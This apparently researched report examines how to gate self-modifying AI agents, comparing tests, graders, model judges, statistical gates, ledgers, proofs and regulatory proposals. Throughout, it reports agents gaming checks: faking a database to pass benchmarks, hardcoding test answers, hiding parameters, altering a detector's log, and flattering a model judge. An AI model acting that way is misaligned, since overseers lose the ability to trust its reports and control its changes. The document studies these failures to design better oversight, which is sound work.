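Tests cover only the cases somebody tries, and an agent can exploit that. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an example from computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent achieved a roughly sixfold speedup in a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new program passed the tests but had stopped storing data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated the values the benchmark expected. For example, if a benchmark always saved 2*k* under the name *k*, a program could return 100 for item 50 without having saved anything.

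The written requirements didn't include the rule that the database must return whatever the user had saved, and the test data were more predictable than real data. A proof gate would have caught the trick if somebody had written the missing requirement, which is short: after a user saves *v* under *k*, a request for *k* returns *v* until somebody changes the value. Testing with random values would also have caught it, with much less work.

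Hidden tests help too. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, one agent wrote a compiler that just looked up each test program in a table and output the stored answer. It passed 97% of the tests the agent could see and none of the hidden ones. Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, agents wrote parts, such as database commands, that passed tests individually but failed when combined.

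Proof doesn't prevent this kind of overfitting when the claim is about speed. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines GenDB-V, a formally verified database engine written by AI agents. Its creators reported that it was 22 to 61 times faster than two established engines. Most of that speedup came from data structures that the agents had prepared for the benchmark's particular queries. In a supposedly fairer mode, the code still relied on what the agents knew about the benchmark's data generator, for example that customer *k* is always in row *k* − 1. The code checks whether this knowledge applies, so its answers can be correct for other data, but there is little reason to expect the same speed.

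*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) measures speed separately from the proof, for single functions and whole applications. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) cites a lean-zip benchmark in which the agents' version compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds and a Rust version took 5.77 seconds, though some other libraries were faster than both.

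### Fixed graders and model judges

*Local-First RSI* (Wang and Kong, 2026) compared a fixed grader, a program that scores every output by the same rules, with a model judge, a language model that gives its own rating. The experiment ran on a single laptop, where one small model rewrote the instructions that another used to shorten texts. The fixed grader checked whether the shortened texts still contained the required items. The judge, a model with 32 billion parameters, rated them from 0 to 10.

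Wang and Kong gave both gates one real improvement and several decoys, which were instructions meant to please a judge without improving the results. In the first trial, the scores changed as follows:

| Candidate | Change in fixed score (maximum 2) | Change in judge's rating (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | +1.07 | −0.07 |
| Flattering phrases | +0.13 | +3.00 |
| Words from the grading criteria | −0.20 | +2.27 |
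| Polished format | 0.00 | +2.73 |

Over three trials, Wang and Kong planted five different decoys a total of 11 times. The gate with the fixed grader accepted none of the 11 and accepted the real improvement every time. The judge accepted eight of the 11 and never chose the real improvement.

The comparison is biased towards the fixed grader because the decoys were designed to fool a judge. Someone trying to fool the grader might write instructions to keep the required items and drop everything else, but none of the five decoys did that. The judge was also small by current standards, and the only real improvement came from Wang and Kong's own earlier runs. Fixed graders can also fail. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) reports failures in the fixed gates of its own agent pipeline, where a person approves any change the pipeline makes to itself.

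A gate can also be so strict that it accepts nothing. Early versions of Wang and Kong's gate went 30 rounds without accepting a change, although average scores had risen. This was partly because the gate pooled the scores for all texts. Suppose five texts score 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, and a change raises each score by 0.1. The average rises from 1.0 to 1.1, which could be noise when scores vary so widely. Comparing each text's score before and after the change shows that all five rose, which would happen by luck once in 32 times. After Wang and Kong switched to paired comparisons and a finer score, seven of nine runs accepted at least two changes. Those runs raised the score from 0.65 to between 1.6 and 2.0.

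### Hidden scores and suspiciously large gains

Ganesan's research agent, The Infinity Machine, shows its agents a public score, but when a task has hidden data, it uses a private score to decide what counts. When the system changes its own prompts or tools, the new version must also cost no more than 1.5 times as much as the old one. If the change raises the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a person must review it before it takes effect, because such a jump may mean the scoring is faulty.

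There is almost no evidence on how well the gate works for self-modification, because it has been applied to only one change that the system derived from its own experience. That change, which added four written lessons, raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost, so the gate rejected it.

Agents also exploited lenient scoring four times in the system's ordinary research tasks, usually within one iteration. One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. An agent found one with five parameters. In the next session, agents turned four of the weights into constants in the program, which weren't counted as parameters, and claimed to have reached one parameter. Another task was to find planets in measurements of starlight. The scoring program gave credit for any number of single dips in brightness, so one agent submitted 240 of them.

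Hiding the score doesn't help if the grader has a loophole. For tasks with an exact answer, the private score comes from running the same verifier again. Ganesan admits that the private scores were only as reliable as the verifiers, and that two of the verifiers had loopholes that agents could exploit for a full iteration before they were fixed.

A gate can also score a real improvement too low. In one run, an agent chose to look for a sorting network that sorts 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and it wrote the verifier itself. The record was 180 comparisons. The agent wrote the scoring range backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, while a record-breaking one with 179 would have scored 0.364. The system tested the verifier on known cases, a second agent attacked it with 23 invalid solutions, and a third agent recomputed the final result. None of these checks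 caught the error, because they tested which solutions the verifier accepted, not whether it ranked them correctly. The error did no harm, since no agent found a network with 179 comparisons.

Human review of large gains has an obvious gap, because three dishonest gains of 0.2 would never trigger it.

### Review by several models

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that can rewrite its own code if a panel of models approves each edit. The system first runs automatic checks and records a digital fingerprint of the edit. The panel then reviews the edit against a written constitution, and the edit can't pass if too few reviewers respond. Finally, the system checks that the fingerprint still matches, so the agent can't substitute a different edit during the review.

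One copy of the agent, called Hope, ran for 161 days up to August 2026 and submitted 1,522 edits to itself for review. The panel recently blocked 63.5% of them. The review is clearly more than a formality, but we can't tell from the block rate how many blocked edits were harmless or how many bad ones got through. Planting bad edits, as Wang and Kong did, would help measure that.

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time, and one objection is enough to block an edit. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the flaw 0.8% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, all three can miss it as much as 20% of the time. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can share blind spots with the agent that wrote the edit. A further review of the whole codebase runs in only one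 of the two modes the owner can choose.

Hope also repaired part of its own review system. Its in-depth self-reviews were failing because they contained too much text for the model to read, so Hope rewrote the code that selects the text to prioritise files that many others depend on. This was a sensible repair, but an agent that controls what reviewers read could hide a bad change from them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent defeated a detector in a similar way, by changing the log that the detector read.

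### Dividing a 5% risk over many changes

Scores also vary by chance, and agents tend to ignore this when they judge their own changes. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) examined 631 notes in which models explained or evaluated changes to their own instructions. The models did not consider in any of these notes that an apparent improvement might be noise.

The risk of accepting a useless edit grows with every attempt. If a gate has a 5% chance of accepting a useless edit, the chance that at least one of 20 independent useless edits passes is 64%, and for 80 edits it is 98%. Choosing among several analyses of the same data raises the risk further. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven models analysed experiments using a method that should have given false positives 5% of the time. The rate was 7.5% for their first analysis and 11.1%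 when they could choose which analysis to report.

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu, Yin and colleagues therefore limits the total risk of accepting a false improvement over the whole run. A simple gate with a total limit of 5% could work like this:

1. Before testing candidate number *n*, the gate gives it a share of the budget equal to 5% ÷ (*n* × (*n* + 1)). The first gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and so on. However many candidates there are, the shares never add up to more than 5%.
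2. The gate runs the old and new versions on tasks that neither has seen, and ignores ties.
3. It keeps a running total that starts at 1. Each time the new version wins, it multiplies the total by 1.5. Each time the new version loses, it multiplies the total by 0.5.
4. It accepts the change if the total reaches 1 divided by the candidate's share, which is 40 for the first candidate. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the change.

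If the new version is no better, it wins at most half the time, so the average multiplier is at most (1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1 and the total doesn't grow on average. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid, because the gate can check the result after every task and stop at any point. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone stops it as soon as the result looks good.

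| Candidate | Share of the risk | Total share used so far | Running total needed | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 120 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% | 240 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 80 | 0.00077% | 4.94% | 129,600 | 30 |

The 80th candidate gets a tiny share of the risk but needs only three times as many wins in a row as the first. Real improvements win less consistently, so they need more tasks. A version that wins 60% of the time would do better with gentler multipliers, such as 1.2 and 0.8. It would then need about 180 tasks that don't end in a tie if it came first, and nearly 600 if it came 80th. If each task takes an hour, that is a lot of agent time.

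*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the risks of successive changes add up in this way even if later changes depend on earlier ones. The paper's gate also checks that gains on tasks the old agent failed outweigh possible losses on tasks it solved. Suppose the old agent fails 40% of tasks, and the gate allows scores on the other 60% to change by 0.05 on average. The loss could then reach 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the gain from the failed tasks must exceed 0.03 plus an allowance for measurement error.

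This makes the last improvements hard to approve. An agent that scores 0.95 and fails 5% of tasks can gain at most 0.05, but the gate has to allow for a loss of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. With a measurement error of 0.01, no change can pass. Cai and colleagues overcome this limit by adding a second rule based on each candidate's measured losses.

All these guarantees assume that the test tasks resemble the agent's future work and that the score measures what people want. Moser and colleagues show that a measured score can rise every round while the true one falls. Adding tasks doesn't correct a biased grader, so the grader needs its own test. According to *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), showing that a grader wrongly passes at most 5% of failures takes about 59 separate failed tasks with no wrong passes. A grader that wrongly passed 5% of failures would have just under a 5% chance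 (0.95<sup>59</sup>) of catching all 59. Repeated runs of one task don't count as separate tests, because the grader tends to repeat the same mistake.

### A cap on what a model can memorise

An agent that changes its own learning system could improve its score by memorising its training data. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proposes a rule with two gates to prevent this. The first requires a clear improvement on validation data, which the agent doesn't train on. The second caps the model's capacity, the largest number of examples that the permitted models could label in every possible way.

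A rule that labels every number above some threshold "yes" has a capacity of 1. It can give a single number either label, but it can't label 3 "yes" and 5 "no". A lookup table with 1,000 entries has a capacity of 1,000 because it can match any 1,000 labels, so fitting them is no evidence that it will label the next example correctly.

The rule accepts a new model only if its capacity is at most *K* and

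*new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)*

Here τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting and ε is the largest likely gap between a model's validation error and its true error. The rule subtracts ε twice because the old model's true error may be lower than its validation error, and the new model's may be higher. Ignoring a constant factor, ε is √((*K* + ln(1/*p*)) ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of validation examples and *p* is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With *K* = 100, a million examples and a 5% risk, ε is about 0.01, so validation error has to fall by about 2 percentage points plus τ.

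With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. The risk doesn't grow with the number of changes, because ε covers every model under the cap at once. The agent can therefore keep using the same validation data, provided somebody fixes the cap and thresholds before seeing the data.

The cap makes the rule impractical for large networks. The standard limit on a network's capacity grows slightly faster than its number of weights. For a network with a million weights, the limit is about 14 million, again ignoring a constant, and reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 140 billion validation examples. Language models have billions of weights, so the rule would require far more examples for them.

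The same paper also warns about proof gates. Its agents change themselves only after formally proving that a change immediately increases their utility. If the utility gives even slight credit for extra capacity, such an agent can keep proving and accepting changes until no amount of data guarantees that it will learn anything general.

### Going back, and two versions at once

Rollback means restoring an earlier version after a change goes wrong. It needs no specification, and it can help with problems nobody foresaw. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and restoring old code brings back its bugs and doesn't recall emails or payments already sent. Ouroboros lets rollbacks skip review because the panel has already approved the earlier version. This makes recovery faster but could restore a fault that reviewers missed.

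A gate that checks each successor separately can miss an increase in their combined permissions. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. The gate finds that each successor stays within the old agent's limits and allows each to spend 100, so together they can spend 200. A proof gate that examined each version's code separately would also miss the increase.

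Two successors could also leak private data together if one has permission to read it and the other has permission to send messages outside the company. If the system starts the new version before stopping the old one, a crash between the two steps can leave both running. If an agent uses 70 of its 100 units before a rollback, the restored version might receive another 100.

Zhu and Wang solve these problems with a shared ledger that the agents can't edit. When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger transfers the remaining budget and stops the old version in one indivisible step. If there are two successors, it divides the budget between them. The ledger treats a rolled-back version as new, so in the example it would get only the remaining 30 units. When people withdraw a permission, every descendant that depends on it loses it too. Zhu and Wang prove these properties assuming that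 every protected action goes through the ledger. A proof gate needs a similar ledger if several versions can run at once.

### How the gates compare

| Gate | What it guarantees | Cost | Speed | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and benchmarks | Correct results in the tested cases | Usually low | Seconds to hours | Untested cases and predictable test data |
| Fixed grader | The same scoring rule for every candidate | Low once someone has written the rule | About 21 minutes per accepted change for Wang and Kong, including the search | Anything the rule doesn't measure |
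| Model judge or panel | Nothing definite | Several model calls per change | Usually minutes | Flattery, shared mistakes and code the reviewers don't see |
| Hidden score with human review | The agent can't see the hidden results | $8.22 for the one change Ganesan tested | 57 minutes for that change, plus any human review | Loopholes in the grader and small dishonest gains |
| Statistical gate | A limit, such as 5%, on the risk of accepting any false improvement | Often hundreds of new tasks per change | Depends on the tasks, and can take days | A biased grader and future tasks unlike the test tasks |
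| Two-gate rule | With high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error | Enormous validation sets for large networks | Fast for small models | Changing conditions and anything other than the error rate |
| Rollback with a shared ledger | The old code can return without regaining spent permissions | Low for each change | Quick once someone notices a problem | Harm already done and actions outside the ledger |
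| Proof gate | The stated property holds in every case the proof covers | High but falling, plus the work of writing a specification | Minutes to days to find a proof, and usually much less to check it | A wrong specification, faults in the trusted base and whether the change helps |

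## Should proof be required, and for which changes?

A company may build a proof gate because it finds one useful, but a requirement would apply even when the proof is slow, expensive or infeasible. Proposals range from requiring proof for every powerful AI system to requiring only a person's approval. Most concern AI in general rather than agents that edit their own code, but each successor such an agent produces is a new system and would have to meet the same standard.

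### Proof for every powerful system

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the most demanding proposal. They start from an adversary cleverer than the people testing for weaknesses. It can find flaws that the tests missed and fabricate evidence that a system is safe. But however intelligent an AI becomes, they argue, "it can't do what is provably impossible", and a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof.

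Under their scheme, powerful hardware would run only programs that carry a proof that they meet the hardware's specification, so a data centre would not start a successor AI without one. AI could write the code and the proof but never the proof checker. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them find gaps in it. Secure hardware would also control changes to the rules themselves, for example by enforcing a voting procedure.

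Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is right in principle for a machine with finite memory, because checking a complete list of everything the machine could do would either prove the property or reveal a violation. But the list can be far too long for anyone to check, so a safe program may have no proof that anyone can find. Their argument is therefore a better reason to design systems that are easy to prove safe than to treat every unproved change as dangerous.

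A bigger difficulty is that Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the systems people deploy to be neural networks. A network would learn first, and other AI tools would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code that a machine can verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes software that took a network trained to add numbers and extracted its method as Python code. A verifier then confirmed that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those that weren't in the training data.

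Addition is easy to specify, and people already knew how to program it, but nobody has turned a leading coding model into verifiable code. Today, this requirement would therefore ban the agents it is meant to govern. Tegmark also suggests in the talk that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. But drug companies meet that standard with statistical evidence from clinical trials, so the comparison supports requiring strong evidence more than requiring mathematical proof.

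### Adding a model of the world

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote a broader proposal with 15 others, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). It calls for three components: a specification of which effects are acceptable, a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The verifier can show that the probability of harm is below some limit, instead of proving that harm is impossible.

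Because aircraft and nuclear power plants have to meet strict safety standards, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the developers of equally dangerous AI should have to demonstrate its safety too. They doubt that tests are enough, since users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release despite months of testing. They use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

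A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its model of the world. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for *n* steps has at least a (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> probability of holding in reality. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000, and 99% if ε is 1 in 100,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that a system could run for a limited period and then stop unless it passes verification again. That would suit a self-modifying agent, which needs a new check after each change anyway.

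The scheme also allows a specification that holds in every possible world, which needs no world model. The narrow properties of a scaffold come close to meeting such a specification. A proof that the scaffold refuses calls above its spending limit doesn't depend on what the model writes or what users want, but it still assumes that the hardware works and that prices are accurate.

### How ARIA's programme changed course

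The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded this approach through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. The programme's web page describes how the plan has changed. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. In the first version of the programme's thesis, from early 2024, ARIA aimed to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

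In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a specialist machine-learning team, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme redirected the team's £18 million to tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

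Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, also gives a political reason. She writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme, which ends in 2027, now focuses on making society more resilient.

This is a reason to doubt that governments will soon agree to require gatekeepers, because the people trying to build that agreement no longer expect it in time. It doesn't show that proofs failed, since ARIA is spending more on proof tools than it had planned. ARIA also says it was wrong to assume that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which matters because a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model that people can use without it.

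### Proof for the small critical parts

A more modest rule would require proof only for changes to the parts of an agent that keep it under control: its permissions, spending limits, shutdown mechanism and gate. Dalrymple and colleagues say that remote kill switches, limits on where hardware can operate and some security guarantees may be feasible even if their most ambitious plans are not. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify that nobody should be able to access a computer without valid credentials.

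These parts are ordinary code and can be small. They also deserve special treatment because a fault in one can disable other protections. If an agent's new planning method is poor, people can stop the agent and restore the old version, but only if the stop mechanism still works.

Even here, the specification needs careful thought. Suppose a scaffold sets a flag when an authorised person presses "stop", and checks the flag before each tool call. The property to prove is that no new call starts once the flag is set. If checking the flag and starting the call are separate steps, the call would still start if someone pressed "stop" between them. The proof fails until the programmer combines the two into one indivisible step, as with the reservation in the spending-cap example.

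But this property doesn't cover calls that are already running. If the agent has just started a ten-hour training job, the job could finish and deploy a successor long after someone pressed "stop". A better specification would also require the scaffold to cancel every job it has started and prevent any successor from starting. It would still fit on a page and wouldn't require anyone to define good behaviour.

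In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic accepts part of this case. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified tools and software but says this is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". The same is true of the modest rule, since an agent with a proved spending limit can still give terrible advice.

### Can anyone write the property down?

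Critics of the larger proposals think that the most serious harms are too complicated to specify or model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain bugs, but not a faulty transistor or a failed landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions. About half of those missions have failed, so by that estimate perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

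Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a machine can't make harmful DNA would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's more basic objection that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

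A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that it attacks a much larger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Dalrymple's group suggests a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and a list of forbidden sequences doesn't require simulating the human body. This is a good reply for that example, but elsewhere in their paper the group proposes bounding the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence, which is much closer to what Dickson criticises.

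Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by saying that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but it doesn't make them more likely to be correct. If most of the danger lies in the assumptions, proving everything else correct removes only a small part of it, as in the Mars example.

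Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs much sooner than with modelling and specification. That prediction has held up well so far, since agents now write very long proofs while experts still get short specifications wrong.

The two sides disagree less about self-modification than their titles suggest. Dickson thinks it worthwhile to keep verifying the code of powerful AI systems, which would include checking whether a scaffold obeys a spending limit. They disagree about claims such as "this successor will never harm anyone", which nobody can yet state precisely enough to prove. Suppose an agent sends ordinary requests to a database somewhere on the internet, and an unusual sequence of them triggers an unknown bug that destroys the data. No proof about the agent alone could have ruled this out. A permission rule could have kept the agent away from that database, but it would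 also have blocked the agent's useful requests.

Dickson also objects that a proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Somebody who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't tell which program is running. Ammann acknowledges this problem and hopes that cryptography and secure hardware can help. The problem is much easier to solve inside a company, because the machines can check each program's fingerprint before starting it.

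### Can companies afford the delay?

Tegmark and Omohundro think the danger justifies a lot of inconvenience and expense, since human survival is worth trillions of dollars. Hatfield-Dodds replies that verified software could not compete with generally capable AI. A company that waits for proofs could lose to a less careful one, which would then build the most powerful agents.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that proof takes less work over time because people can reuse specifications and verification tools for each new system. That is plausible for a spending limit, which can stay the same for years, but less so for a new planning method, which needs a new specification.

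The delay also depends on how much of the agent the rule covers. Suppose agents at a company make 1,000 changes a week and each proof takes six hours of machine time. Proving every change safe would take 6,000 hours a week. If only ten changes touch the protected code, those proofs take 60 hours, and the other 990 changes need only a quick check that they stay outside it. This works if the rest of the agent can't write to the protected code or bypass it, so the company has to establish that separation first.

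A national law would reduce the competitive disadvantage among companies in that country, because they would all have to comply, but not against companies abroad. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard and why ARIA's doubts about international agreement matter. But the less a rule slows companies down, the less they need their competitors to adopt it. For example, a company already has its own reasons to want a spending limit that works.

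Some changes can't wait for even a quick proof, for instance when attackers are exploiting a bug. A rule could let people shut the agent down or reduce its permissions without a new proof, but require one before the agent regains those permissions.

### Would a proof make people careless?

The word "proved" could lead managers to drop other safeguards, even when the theorem covers very little. Tegmark and Omohundro encourage this by describing their approach as the only guaranteed way to control AI. Dickson objects to such language because engineers who model bridges and drones estimate failure rates rather than offering guarantees.

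Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including monitoring a system while it runs for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a simpler backup ready to take over. Ammann warns that as machines produce more proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine these more carefully.

These are sensible precautions, but a company under pressure may not take them. Accurate labels would help, because a certificate that reads "this scaffold starts no call that would take recorded spending above 100" is harder to misread than one that reads "verified safe".

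A badly written requirement could make the problem worse. If a law demanded a proof without naming the property to be proved, a company could comply with a nearly meaningless theorem, just as some agents replaced theorems with "True". Somebody therefore has to choose the property that the rule will name.

### Who should write the specification?

An agent shouldn't write the top-level specification for its own gate, since it could choose one that permits whatever it wants to do. A company also has a conflict of interest, though a milder one, because a weak specification is cheaper to meet. A regulator has less reason to weaken the specification but usually knows less about the system.

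Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like society to decide the acceptable level of risk through "collective deliberation". They see public specifications as an advantage of their approach, because outsiders can read and dispute them. Ammann's programme is funding research on how to combine the preferences of people who disagree about risk, which suggests nobody has a satisfactory method yet.

People can set small controls without a theory of everyone's preferences. An agent's owner can decide that it may spend 100, and a regulator can require that an authorised person be able to stop it. The hard questions are who counts as authorised and who may change the list of authorised people.

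A proof can't settle whether a rule should be loosened. If an agent's spending limit rises from 100 to 200, the new version no longer guarantees that spending stays within 100, so a sound proof check would reject the change under the old specification. The same applies to any loosened rule. A person or an institution has to decide whether the new rule is acceptable, so even a strict proof requirement needs human approval for such changes.

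### Approval by people

Some proposals rely mainly on human approval. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, agreed by scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in March 2024, would let an AI system copy or improve itself only with people's explicit approval and help. The same limit applies to an AI that builds a new system of similar or greater ability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines. The statement suggests mathematical proof as one way to do this, alongside rigorous tests and quantitative guarantees.

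A later IDAIS statement, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, calls for developers to demonstrate this to their national authorities. By 2026 the dialogues focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the latest declaration treats loss of control as a broader challenge still to come.

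Others would restrict self-improvement without asking for proof. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opposes any system designed so that it can improve itself autonomously. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) would allow fully automated self-improvement only if people can monitor it and halt it if necessary.

People can object to a change for reasons that no specification anticipated, and others can hold them responsible for approving it. In Irregular's experiment, an engineer asked to approve the deployment might well have noticed, without needing a formal definition of bad behaviour, that it would also replace the coding agent's own model.

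But human review is slow. If agents propose 1,000 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, a company needs about 21 people reviewing for eight hours a day. They may start approving changes they haven't understood. The IDAIS statement also doesn't say whether a person must approve each change or may approve a whole run. One approval could have covered all 80 rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine, including any change the person would have rejected.

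Approval and proof work better together, because people can approve the specification and the permissions, and a proof checker can then confirm that each routine change stays within them. The two approaches also share supporters, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who helped found the dialogues and co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

### What existing rules require after a change

No law or published lab policy appears to require AI agents to prove that the changes they make to themselves are safe. The closest existing rules cover changes to aircraft software, medical devices and AI products.

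Aviation has the most experience with formal proof. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, allows but doesn't require companies to use formal methods in place of some tests and reviews. A company that chooses proof must show that its method is sound, justify its assumptions and still run some tests on the real hardware. Any company that changes certified software must work out which parts the change affects and verify those again. A proof gate for AI agents could follow the same principle, so that an edit to a spreadsheet tool wouldn't require a new proof about the shutdown code.

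The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device's software in advance. When a manufacturer applies for approval of a device, it can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let a company use new images to retrain a program that detects skin cancer, provided the program's accuracy on a separate test set doesn't fall. It wouldn't let the company use the program to diagnose a different disease.

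This approach would suit self-modifying agents well. People would decide in advance which kinds of change are routine and what evidence each needs, such as a proof for permission code or a test for prompts. Anything outside the plan would go to a person. But the FDA expects a modest number of specific changes, while a coding agent may invent one that nobody listed, so a plan for an agent would have to set limits on changes instead of listing them.

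The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is an unplanned change that affects whether the system complies with the Act, or one that alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count. An agent's unexpected retraining of its own model would not be exempt.

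The Act also covers general-purpose models, but small changes can fall below its threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning usually takes far less. Irregular showed that a modest amount of retraining can remove a refusal, so computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety.

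These rules also apply mainly to products that companies sell or put into use, so an agent that a laboratory uses only to develop its next model may fall outside them. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers some internal use by requiring large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from it, but it doesn't require proof. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks treated AI that can speed up AI research as a risk needing safeguards. Neither required formal proof that an agent's changes were safe.

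Proposed US laws focus on monitoring and shutdown. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, track how far AI develops its own successors. Federal evaluators could ask companies how much of this work happens without human review. FindLaw reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require some developers to keep the ability to shut down or slow dangerous systems. A proof could support a developer's claim that its switch works, but the bill mainly requires developers to have that ability.

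IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that the same federal centre write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists specification and verification only as research priorities.

### What a rule could ask for now

A rule could therefore require proof where people can state the property and the code is small enough to isolate, and require other evidence elsewhere. The table applies this rule to the changes an agent can make. It assumes the agent cannot install a change without going through the gate.

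| Kind of change | What a rule could require now | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, notes and standing instructions | Tests on new tasks and a saved earlier version, but no proof | The model may respond badly in situations nobody tested |
| Tools and scaffold code outside the controls | A sandbox or type check that keeps the code within existing permissions, plus tests of whether it helps | The agent can do harm within its permissions |
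| Code for permissions, spending limits or shutdown | A full proof against a specification that people control, plus tests on the real system | The specification may be wrong or incomplete |
| A higher limit or wider permissions | Approval by a named person | The person may misjudge the risk |
| Several successors running at once | A proof that a shared ledger divides the budget and permissions between them | The successors may act outside the ledger |
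| Faster training code that should give the same results | A proof that it matches the original in exact arithmetic, plus tests for rounding errors | The original may have been wrong |
| Reward code and training data | A proof that the reward code can't read forbidden inputs, fingerprints of approved data, and human review of the reward | The model may learn something nobody intended |
| New weights | Broad tests, a person's approval of the exact weights, and a proved rule that the system loads no others | Honesty and most other behaviour remain unproved |
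| The evaluator | Human approval and a comparison of old and new scores on known cases | Both versions may share a flaw |
| A faster proof checker for the same logic | A proof that it accepts nothing the old checker couldn't prove, and installation by people | A bug in the old checker may let a bad replacement through |
| The gate's specification, axioms or logic | Human approval, with independent review | The reviewers may miss a mistake that affects every later change |
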